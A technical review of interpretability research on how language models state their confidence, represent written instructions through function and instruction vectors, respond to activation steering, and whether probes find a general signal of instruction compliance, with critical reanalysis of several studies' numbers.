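If p and c are both 20%, the ECE is 0, the Brier score is 0.16 and the AUROC is 0.5. The model would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, like Model A in the earlier example. If 30% of the answers were right, however, a constant report could do no better than 0.21, and a Brier score of 0.161 would be good evidence of discrimination. Interpreting the score therefore requires the model's accuracy, which the results tables omit. An AUROC would have settled the question, but the study doesn't report one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason.

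Increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best ECE, improving it from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the Brier score's p(1 − p) term did not change, whatever the accuracy p. If the calibration term improved along with the ECE, the resolution term must have fallen by at least 0.015. In that case, stated confidence at the stronger setting was closer to accuracy on average but less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

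The MMLU results also need a baseline. A model that always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy. The best intervention on Qwen scored 0.263, which is worse, and the best on Llama scored 0.242, which is only slightly better.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their interventions with methods that adjust the reported confidence afterwards without changing the model. One of these, Platt scaling, passes the confidence number through an S-shaped curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

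| Model and questions | ECE before | Best circuit intervention | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen (questions from Google searches) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better every time, even though the team tested it on questions it had not been fitted to, while the circuit results use the steering strength that worked best on the same questions being scored. Platt scaling applies a rising curve, which keeps the reports in the same order, so it reached these low ECEs without any gain in AUROC. The interventions do establish that these components strongly influence how high the reported confidence is. Whether altering them helps a model recognise its mistakes remains untested.

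### Teaching a model to report its success rate

Another approach is to train the model to write better ratings. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, publicly registering the plan before running the tests. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should report, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the model's most common answer to a question with the confidence set for that question.

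The target that Cacioli calls "self-consistency" is the model's success rate, as in the earlier P(IK) experiments, because it counts the answers that match an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly self-consistent but gets a target of 5%. The ten-sample count had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions because it was computed using the correct answers to those questions, so it isn't a fair benchmark for the trained reports.

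The original plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and the confidence reports remained saturated, so the plan's rules required stopping. The training failed because the model had got 963 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, with few in between. The filter therefore removed nearly every example of low confidence, and the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

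Cacioli then dropped the filter, which was not part of the registered plan, and trained on all 2,000 questions.

| Version | AUROC | Near-maximum reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 97.7% | 57.2% |
| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 98.4% | 49.6% |
| Trained without the filter | 0.774 | 49.8% | 49.7% |

A control model trained with the confidence targets shuffled between questions had an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. The improvement therefore depended on matching each question with its own target, and training on a mix of high and low numbers was not enough.

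The trained model reported either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22% of those it rated 5%, giving an ECE of about 0.18. The reports separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well but are too extreme, whereas a constant report of 20% could be well calibrated but would not separate them at all. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would correct most of the miscalibration. The reports' AUROC is still lower than the 0.837 of the best probe on the untrained model, so training did not get the model to report all the information that could be decoded from it.

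Accuracy dropped by about the same amount with and without the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the cause. The drop still complicates the result, because the model may have changed its answers in ways that made them easier to rate. Training it to repeat its original answer word for word before the rating would remove this problem.

On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. Training on trivia is unlikely to have taught the model that much about other subjects. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which required a different parser, so the accuracy gain may come largely from the format. Cacioli calls the rescue exploratory. It used one model and one training run per condition, and needs a registered replication.

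### Training, prompting and readout

Overconfidence partly comes from post-training. On four benchmarks, Miao and Ungar's base Llama model had a mean stated confidence of 45–52% without steering, compared with 88% for the instruction-tuned version. Qwen's rose from 60–67% to 88%, while Mistral's hardly changed. These comparisons are rough, because Miao and Ungar don't name the questions used for the tuned models, and in another of their tables the base Llama model's stated confidence is only 19–24% on three of the same benchmarks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which covers six open-weight models, also finds that instruction tuning harms calibration. But base models can be badly calibrated too (Mistral's ECE is 0.351), so post-training can't be the only cause.

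The same study of six models also found an "ownership bias", in which a model gave an answer up to 26% more confidence when the chat format marked it as the model's own than when a user supplied the identical answer. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence. But the label can't explain the whole preference. In the Henry Feilden example and others like it, the model's confidence fell even though the substitutes also appeared as its own words, so it must have been responding to what the answers said.

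Prompt changes are attractive because they need no access to the model's activations. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will reduce its ECE, even if it lowers confidence equally on every answer. A prompt that makes the model more cautious must also improve AUROC to show that the model's stated confidence is better informed.

Miao and Ungar attribute the gap to a readout failure, in which the model has information about correctness but loses it before reporting its confidence. The best evidence for this comes from Gemma 3 4B, where stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.837 for the probe. The evidence is weaker for larger models. In Gemma 3 27B, log-probability predicted correctness only slightly better than stated confidence did, so by that comparison much less information was lost. If stated confidence instead expresses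 commitment, as Kumaran proposes, the model reports its internal state accurately, but that state is a poor guide to correctness.

Steering along the accuracy direction would help decide between these accounts. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction. If steering along the accuracy direction left the reports unchanged, the model would not be using that information, as they claim. If the reports changed, the model would already be using it, and the remaining question would be what outweighs it.

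If there is a readout failure, training is its most likely cause. Models learn to write confidence ratings largely from human text and from feedback on whole responses, neither of which necessarily reflects how often that particular model is right. Cacioli's experiment fits this explanation, since training on 2,000 examples tied to the model's own record was enough to turn saturated reports into informative ones. Comparing the accuracy and confidence directions before and after such training would show how the change happened. If the directions became more alike, the model probably learned to use information it already had.

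## How an instruction is represented and selects a computation

A user can specify a task by describing it ("Map a country to its capital city") or by giving worked examples (Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago). Either way, the model has to identify the task before it can apply it to a new country. Researchers studying worked examples found an activation that makes the model do the task when added to a run whose prompt contains no examples. Later work looked for similar activations produced by written instructions.

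### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested over 40 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or putting verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained several worked examples followed by a new input. To find the attention heads that carry the task to the last token, they used the following procedure:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
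2. Run the model on prompts where the answers are shuffled between the examples, which hides the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, and keep those with the largest effects across all tasks.

In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

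function vector = Σ (average output of head a on the task), over the selected heads a

The team then gave GPT-J only a new input and added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, with no selection of heads, raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These tests used only inputs that the model gets right with ten examples in the prompt, so the percentages measure how much of that performance the vector recovers.

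Favouring likely answers explains only part of a function vector's effect, and it explains much more for capitals than for antonyms. Applying the unembedding to the country–capital vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top tokens. To test how much this matters, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favour the same top 100 tokens as the originals. The new antonym vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original, and the new capitals vector scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2%. Function vectors also stopped working when the team added them in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process them.

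Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. For example, a vector for "give the capital of the last country in this list" can be made by taking the vector for the capital of the first country, adding the one for copying the last item and subtracting the one for copying the first. In GPT-J, this vector scored 60%, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt and 15% for a function vector extracted from such examples. The same arithmetic scored only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translation.

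Hendel and colleagues independently discovered "task vectors" in 2023. These come directly from the residual stream rather than from selected attention heads, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that both task vectors and function vectors tend to work only when taken from the colons just before an answer, and its attempts to use function vectors in Gemma 3 models failed.

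### Instructions and examples use different heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues applied the same method to written instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so in step 2 they replaced it with irrelevant text to which the model assigns about the same probability: a random sequence of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models.

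The heads for instructions were mostly different from those for worked examples. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects for each, instructions and examples shared 7 in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two use "partly overlapping mechanisms". That description is fair, because the overlap is far above chance. Two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

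Some of the difference may come from the choice of irrelevant prompts. Shuffled examples still show that every answer is a capital city, so the search finds heads that supply the missing link between each country and its capital. Irrelevant text doesn't show what kind of answer to give, so the search on instructions may also select heads that carry the type of answer.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two vectors may carry different information, but part of the benefit comes from the strength of the intervention, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models.

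### The last token of an instruction

These vectors come from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the instruction earlier, before the model reads the input. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They compared the base model with versions released after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and after direct preference optimisation (further training on pairs of better and worse responses).

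They wrote pairs of tasks with the same inputs and different instructions. In one pair, the model had to give either the comparative form or the antonym of an adjective, so only the instruction determines whether the answer for "cold" should be "colder" or "hot". In another, the model had to state either an animal's typical colour or whether the animal can fly. They also used four tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

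The patching experiment works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by "cold", and save the activations at the full stop.
2. Run the model on a filler token followed by "cold".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the filler's activation at one or more layers with the saved activation from the same layer.
4. Measure how far "hot" rises in the model's ranking of next tokens.

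The full stop comes before "cold", so its activation can't contain the answer. If patching helps, the activation must contain information about the task. The team's main measure is the reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the answer's position in the ranking (1 for the top token and 0.01 for the hundredth).

Patching helped most at particular layers and combinations of layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the patched activations instruction vectors and conclude that the model represents an instruction "eagerly", right after reading it. This resembles the cached account of stated confidence, in which a model stores an evaluation before anyone asks for it.

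They also say that the last instruction token holds sufficient information about the instruction, but this claim is too strong. Patching raised the average reciprocal rank by at most 0.17 on the paired tasks for any pair of layers, and by at most 0.01 on the BIG-bench tasks in the post-trained 1-billion-parameter models. Patching therefore restores only part of the instruction's effect, and sometimes almost none.

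### Superadditivity

The effect of patching two layers is superadditive if it is larger than the sum of their separate effects:

effect(A and B) > effect(A) + effect(B)

The numbers in this table are invented to show what that means.

| Layers patched | Rank of the right answer | Reciprocal rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01 | – |
| Layer 4 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Layer 8 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
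| Both | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The separate gains add up to 0.07, but patching both layers together gives 0.24. This could be because the input tokens can attend to the patched position in many layers. The information they get from it at layer 8 might be useful only if they already got some from it at layer 4.

Superadditivity is a problem for methods that score one component at a time, because those scores don't measure what the components do together. Restoring each layer separately gives scores of 0.03 and 0.04, so a researcher who discards everything below 0.05 would miss both layers. Starting with both layers restored and removing one at a time overstates their combined effect. The gain falls by 0.20 without layer 4 and by 0.21 without layer 8, which adds up to more than the whole effect.

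A causal graph can represent such an interaction, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues go as far as arguing that it can't. A variable in a causal graph can depend on its inputs in any way, including one that requires both, as the carry in addition does. The problem is scoring components separately and assuming that their effects add up.

They report that instruction vectors are superadditive in every model and task, but their results are mixed. The table shows gains in average reciprocal rank for the 1-billion-parameter models. The team listed only the ten largest separate effects, so for any other layer the table gives the highest value its effect could have.

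| Checkpoint and task | Layers | Each layer alone | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, whether an animal can fly | 4 and 8 | At most 0.05 each | 0.17 |
| Base, an animal's colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Supervised, antonyms | 3 and 14 | 0.14 and at most 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Preference-tuned, antonyms | 0 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.07 |

The effect is clearly superadditive only in the first row. In the last row, patching both layers has a smaller effect than patching either one alone. The team's significance tests add little support because they give the same result for single layers, where there is no pair to test.

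The reciprocal rank can itself create superadditivity. Moving an answer from 100th to 10th place adds 0.09, while moving it from 10th to first adds 0.9. Two patches that each raise the answer's logit by the same amount could therefore increase the reciprocal rank much more together than the sum of their separate increases, even if their effects on the logit are additive.

Logits avoid this problem, and one result suggests that some of the interaction is real. On the colour task, patching layers 6 and 14 of the base model together raised the answer's logit by 1.15. Patching layer 6 alone raised it by 0.55, and patching layer 14 alone raised it by at most 0.37. But the team warns that a patch can raise the logits of all tokens at once, which would not help the model choose the right answer.

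### Whether the vector selects a circuit

Because of the interactions, Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoided patching when they studied what happens after the instruction. They instead replaced each nonlinear step in the model with a linear map that gives the same result for one particular input. The model's output is then a sum of paths, each of which starts at an input token and passes through a particular series of heads. There are too many paths to check them all, so the team followed each head only to the token it attends to most, and later to the top two. They kept the paths that, on their own, place the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

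More of these paths usually started at the last instruction token than at other tokens. The flying task is an exception that fits their account well. Its instruction is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The most paths started at the first full stop, where the task description is already complete.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then compared which heads lay on the paths for different instructions. The heads in the first two layers were nearly the same for comparatives, antonyms and colours, while those in later layers differed. They infer that a shared early circuit builds the instruction vector, which then selects a circuit for the task. They call instruction vectors "circuit selectors".

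This evidence is correlational. The method picks paths by whether they favour the right answer, and "colder" and "hot" are different answers, so the late heads would probably differ somewhat even if the vector selected nothing. A researcher could use the team's paired tasks to test directly whether the vector selects the circuit. In a run that asks for the antonym of "cold", they would replace the activation at the full stop with the one from the comparative instruction. If the vector does select the circuit, the later heads should switch to the comparative pattern and the answer should change to "colder". The patching experiments don't test this because they used a filler instead of a competing instruction.

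Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim that base models can build instruction vectors but need instruction tuning before the vectors can select circuits. They traced paths only in the 1-billion-parameter models, and the differences between checkpoints are small. For antonyms, they note that most of the best three-layer combinations in the post-trained models include layer 14 or 15, while most in the base model include layer 0 or 1. But seven of the base model's ten best combinations also include layer 14 or 15, compared with eight after supervised fine-tuning and nine after preference tuning.

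Patching doesn't show the expected benefit of post-training either. On the flying task, patching the best pair of layers produced a gain of 0.17 in the base model but only 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.04 after preference tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors from post-trained models can steer base models, which suggests that base models can already act on such vectors. Function vectors also work in base models such as GPT-J. It is more likely that base models already have many of the circuits and that post-training makes written instructions produce vectors that activate them more reliably.

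### Steering with the difference an instruction makes

For constraints on a whole reply, such as "use only lowercase letters", Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed a vector for each constraint from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain it:

v = average of (h with the instruction − h without it)

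Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. With u for v scaled to length 1, they steered by setting

h′ = h + c·u, where c = (average of h·u on prompts with the instruction) − h·u

This brings the activation's component along u to its usual level for prompts that contain the instruction. If the component is already at that level, c is zero and the activation stays the same. They applied the change at one layer and at every token, because models tend to follow an instruction less closely as they generate more text.

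The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B on prompts from IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. Without a format instruction in the prompt, the models met the format constraint by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied 60 to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four.

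Steering worked poorly when the instruction required the reply to end with a particular sentence. That sentence varied from prompt to prompt, so averaging across prompts probably removed the information about it.

For length, they computed a brevity vector from requests such as "The answer should be brief" and varied its strength by hand. On one request for a film plot, Phi-3's reply shrank from 324 words without steering to 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. When the prompt set a maximum of one, two, three, four or five sentences, steering with the same vector at strength 20 improved compliance with every limit.

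Each required word had its own vector, built from only 20 examples. Adding the vector made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B include the word more often, and subtracting it made them use the word less.

Steering Phi-3 with two vectors at once also improved compliance with both constraints, whether the pair was a format and a shorter reply or lowercase text and an excluded word. The team added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, because earlier research had found that merging several vectors into one mostly fails. They did not test conflicting constraints.

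GPT-4o checked the quality of the replies by writing five yes-or-no questions about each request and answering them for each reply. Steering usually lowered the scores slightly, by about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. In a few cases, steering produced repetition or nonsense.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A steering vector is a single direction that may combine several concepts. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, tried to separate them using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They worded each instruction six ways in four languages, since a vector computed from one wording may work only for that wording. They then scored each feature by how often adding the instruction turned it on:

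score = share of prompts where the feature is active with the instruction and inactive without it

They steered with the 15 highest-scoring features, adding each one's direction at its average strength on prompts where the model follows the instruction.

No single feature was enough to make the model follow an instruction. For French translation, steering never worked with either the top feature or a feature whose most activating texts were about translation. Performance stayed near zero with up to 5 features, peaked at 15 and declined with more. He et al. conclude that an instruction combines several concepts. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that one feature at its average strength is too weak to change the output. Steering with one feature at 15 times that strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

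GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. In Gemma 2 2B, about a quarter of the steered replies fully followed the instruction to translate into French, although the paper reports strict accuracy of over 30% across tasks. About 65 to 70% followed it at least loosely, close to the 75% for prompting. The loose standard is very lenient, since one reply that met it was a garbled mix of English and French that mentioned a "French translation".

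He and colleagues steered at the last layer because steering one layer earlier cut loose accuracy from 64% to 33%, and steering at still earlier layers failed completely. Function vectors, by contrast, stop working in late layers. A vector added at the last layer can change the next token's probabilities, as the output of a last-layer entropy neuron does, but it can't select a later circuit. One of the highest-scoring features for French translation mainly raises the logits of words such as "French", "France" and "Paris". Steering probably makes French words more likely, and the model then continues in French because the text already contains some. This can improve compliance without showing how the model normally processes the instruction.

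### Representing an instruction and obeying it

A model can represent an instruction accurately and still fail to follow it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues reworded each of their eight instructions in 200 ways and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last instruction token. The probe identified the task with over 98% accuracy in both base and post-trained models. Instructions about animals and adjectives use different words, so the probe may have relied partly on vocabulary. The result still suggests that base models' activations distinguish between instructions the models may not follow.

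Word exclusion shows the distinction more clearly. Stolfo and colleagues first computed vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". These vectors raised the logit of the forbidden word, so adding them would have made the model more likely to use it. The average difference had captured which word the instruction was about, but not that the model should avoid it, so the team excluded words by subtracting the vector for including them.

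In one example, a user asked for the steps of a procedure and told the model not to use the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps", and steering removed the word. The success of steering doesn't show why the original reply failed, because subtracting a vector that favours "step" would suppress the word even if the prompt had not contained the ban. The model may still have represented the ban too weakly for it to affect the reply.

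They also found that vectors computed on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models improved compliance in the base versions, and that in the 2-billion-parameter model these vectors worked better than the base model's own. This result is ambiguous in the same way. Base models may have the circuits needed to follow the instruction but produce a weaker vector when they process it. Alternatively, the vectors may act directly on the output. The JSON vector, for instance, makes opening brackets more likely.

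A better test would copy the activation at the end of the instruction from a run where the model followed it into a run where the model didn't. If failures begin with a weak representation of the instruction, this should improve compliance. If compliance doesn't improve, the failure probably arises later, when the model uses the instruction to write its reply. The two runs would need different requests with the same constraint, because all runs on the same prompt have the same activation at that point.

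## Whether models carry a general signal of compliance

A model that represents an instruction may still break it, so researchers have looked for a compliance signal in the activations that indicates whether a reply will satisfy its instruction or already has. The signal would be general if a single probe could detect it for a word limit, a banned word and a required language. A monitor could then catch violations of instructions it was not trained on.

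### Predicting compliance before the reply

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for a general signal of compliance in the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are weak by current standards.

The team paired five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a resume or a joke about programmers. The instructions were to include certain keywords, avoid certain words, use a word at least a set number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact phrase. Because the tasks were the same for every type, a probe could not use the topic to identify the type of instruction. IFEval's programs marked each reply as a success or a failure, and the team trained linear probes to predict the mark from a single activation.

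To test on unseen tasks, they trained on 70 tasks and tested on the other 30, with all five types of instruction in both sets. To test on unseen instructions, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth. The table gives AUROCs from layer 14, or layer 16 in the larger Llama.

| Model | Unseen tasks, before the reply | Unseen tasks, halfway through | Unseen tasks, end of the reply | Unseen instruction type, before the reply |
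|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that, before a model starts to reply, its internal state may indicate whether it will follow an instruction. They call the probe's direction the instruction-following dimension, but infer from the last column that no single dimension covers all instructions.

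Training on more types of instruction did not help. With 23 types and 20 tasks for each, the average AUROC on unseen instructions was between 0.44 and 0.57. The AUROC for single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but the extremes came from very few cases. The 0.94 is for Mistral on the instruction to avoid commas, which it followed on only about one of 20 prompts.

### The type of instruction as a shortcut

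The models followed some types of instruction much more often than others. Llama 2 7B complied at least 76% of the time with instructions on keywords, word frequency and placeholders, but only 24% of the time when told to use a required ending and 19% when told to avoid banned words. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by detecting the type of instruction.

Heo and colleagues report the success rate for each instruction type, so we can calculate how well this shortcut would do. The last column below gives the AUROC from scoring every prompt by its type's success rate.

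| Model | Probe on unseen tasks | Instruction type alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The comparison assumes that each probe's AUROC pools the five instruction types, as the data split implies. If so, the probes did slightly worse than a lookup table with one entry per type. Relying on instruction type would also explain why the probes failed on unseen types, because recognising the type can't separate successes from failures when every test prompt has the same type. AUROCs calculated within each type would show whether the probes detected anything else.

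*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much a baseline of this kind can matter. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and trained probes to predict from the end of the prompt which of these a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. That is 18.8 points better than always guessing "left out" (65.0%), but only 6.4 points better than guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient, whatever the dish (77.4%).

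The remaining 6.4 points may not reflect compliance either. Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, and the probe may have detected whether a dish normally contains them. The probed recipes also seem to come from a model that had not learned the ban, since only 19% of them left out garlic, while about 90% of the ingredient lists from the successfully trained models left out all five ingredients.

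### Steering and wording

Heo and colleagues also steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. Success rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, from 57–71% to 59–74%. Adding random directions instead lowered them by 2 to 8 points. Steering Mistral in the opposite direction reduced its success rate from 58% to 54%. GPT-4's ratings of how well the models did the task stayed about the same or improved.

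The direction therefore has some effect, but it may be superficial. If the team changed only that activation, as their description implies, the limit on last-layer entropy neurons applies here too, and steering could affect the reply only through its first token.

To interpret the direction, the researchers took 20 prompts with banned words and made three kinds of changes to each, using a more familiar task, an easier instruction, or different wording with the same meaning. They wrote five versions for each kind of change, averaged the versions' activations, and measured how closely the shift from the original prompt's activations aligned with the direction. In both Llama 2 models, the shift from rewording aligned more closely than the shifts from the other changes. They conclude that compliance depends more on how a prompt is phrased than on how difficult it is.

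This goes beyond the evidence. The experiment measured which way the activations moved but did not test whether the models complied more often with the reworded prompts. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the shift, so an easier instruction could move the activation further along the direction overall. Wording does affect compliance, but researchers would need to show that rewordings that move the activation further along this direction also increase compliance to connect the two.

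### A test for a universal mechanism

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, asked whether models represent "the constraint is satisfied" separately from the skills each instruction requires. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on nine tasks: character counts, word counts, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality.

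Rocchetti and Ferrara collected text from four language models and existing datasets, then ran each prompt and response through the model being probed, which had not written the responses itself. They trained specialist probes to recognise compliance on one task each, and a general probe to recognise it on all nine. The table gives accuracy averaged over all layers, positions and types of probe, where chance is 0.5.

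| Probe | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Word inclusion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average of all nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The general probe beat the topic specialist in all three models and scored only 4 to 8 points below the specialists' average, although Rocchetti and Ferrara say it consistently did worse than the specialists. A gap of that size could appear even if the models had a general signal, because a specialist can combine that signal with cues that work only on its own task.

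Some of the specialists may have used such cues. Instructions to include a word and to exclude it require the same check, with the labels reversed, so a probe that detected compliance should do about equally well on both. But the exclusion probes scored 7 to 15 points higher. A classifier trained only on the responses, without the prompts, would help show how much of the accuracy comes from differences between the responses themselves.

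Transfer between tasks was mostly weak, with exceptions. For example, Llama's topic probe scored 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion, two tasks it was not trained on.

They also tested whether the probes relied on the same directions. For each task, they trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until a new probe scored below 55%. They then removed all of those directions from another task's activations and measured

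normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, if the other task's probe falls from 90% to 70%, it loses half of its advantage over the 50% expected by chance. Most removals had little effect. In most of the exceptions, the effect between two tasks ran in only one direction. Llama's topic probe, for instance, got worse without the directions for sentiment and word exclusion. Removing the general probe's directions barely affected most of the task-specific probes.

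That last result is the best evidence against a shared signal, although a specialist probe might not need the shared signal if its own task offers easier cues. Rocchetti and Ferrara call the test "causal ablation", but it changes only the probe's input and not the model's computation, so it cannot show which directions the model uses to follow instructions.

The final comparison used open-ended text with no instruction, such as "What a beautiful". If the probes' directions are specific to constraints, activations on this text should have only a small component along those directions. In Llama, the component was small for most tasks. In Qwen, it was often larger for open-ended text than for text written under a constraint, so Qwen's probes seem to rely on general features of language. But the open-ended text also lacked the chat format, and Llama's result may partly reflect that difference.

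Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction following is "skillful coordination" of separate abilities, with no universal mechanism. Their results count against a strong linear signal that works for every instruction, as does the failure of Heo and colleagues' probes on unseen instructions. A weaker or nonlinear signal is still possible, and neither study tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

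### Predicting a reply and judging a text

The two studies seem to conflict on when compliance can be predicted. Heo and colleagues could predict success from the prompt alone. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that their probes were near chance on the tokens between the prompt and the response, then reached 85 to 95% accuracy during the response and peaked at its final token. They infer that models monitor their compliance while writing and do little planning beforehand.

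Their dataset could not have revealed planning. Half of the responses were violations, which the team made by swapping correct responses between versions of a prompt. For example, a positive review counts as a success after "Write a positive review" and as a failure after "Write a negative review". Each prompt therefore appears with both good and bad responses, and the activation just before the response is the same for both. A probe at that position has to score about 50%, however much the model has planned. Any plan would also be for the model's own reply, so it would not indicate whether a text from another source complies.

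Heo and colleagues recorded the model's own reply to each prompt, one per prompt, so a probe could learn which prompts lead to failure. The two studies measure different properties, much as P(IK) and P(True) do, so a model could have both kinds of compliance signal or only one.

The findings still disagree about what happens during the reply. Heo and colleagues' probes scored only 0.54 to 0.58 halfway through, which is hard to reconcile with constant monitoring. The scores may be low because their models' own failures were less obvious than a swapped response. Some failures also had not happened yet, such as failing to end with the right phrase. The halfway token is also a different word in every reply, which makes it harder for a probe to find a consistent pattern in a few hundred examples.

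High probe accuracy during a response is weak evidence that the model monitors its compliance. A negative review is surprising after a request for a positive one, so the probe may only be detecting unexpected text. The log-probability of the response would be a useful baseline. Even a signal that specifically tracked the mismatch between instruction and response would show only that the model can recognise a violation in text it reads, not that it checks and corrects its own writing.

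A better experiment would sample about twenty replies to each prompt from the model being studied. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict the share of replies that comply. A second probe, applied during the reply, could be tested on whether it ranks compliant replies above violations of the same prompt. This second probe couldn't succeed by detecting the type of instruction, because that is the same for all twenty replies. To test whether the model monitors its own compliance, the researcher would change the signal halfway through a reply and see whether the model corrects it.

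Long reasoning may make such predictions harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before generation to predict whether a model will solve a task, which tests correctness rather than compliance. For GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear probe 0.76. The paper suggests that linear probes stop working because reasoning changes the representations. But the activations were recorded before the model wrote any reasoning, so only the reasoning setting could have changed them. Whether the model solves the task may also depend on steps it has not yet taken.

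### How built-in reasoning changes which constraints fail

A model with a single compliance mechanism should tend to get better or worse at all constraints together. Senthil Kumar (2026) found a different pattern in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, which tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with built-in reasoning on and off, using the same weights and task prompts. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts fully satisfied by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between success and failure.

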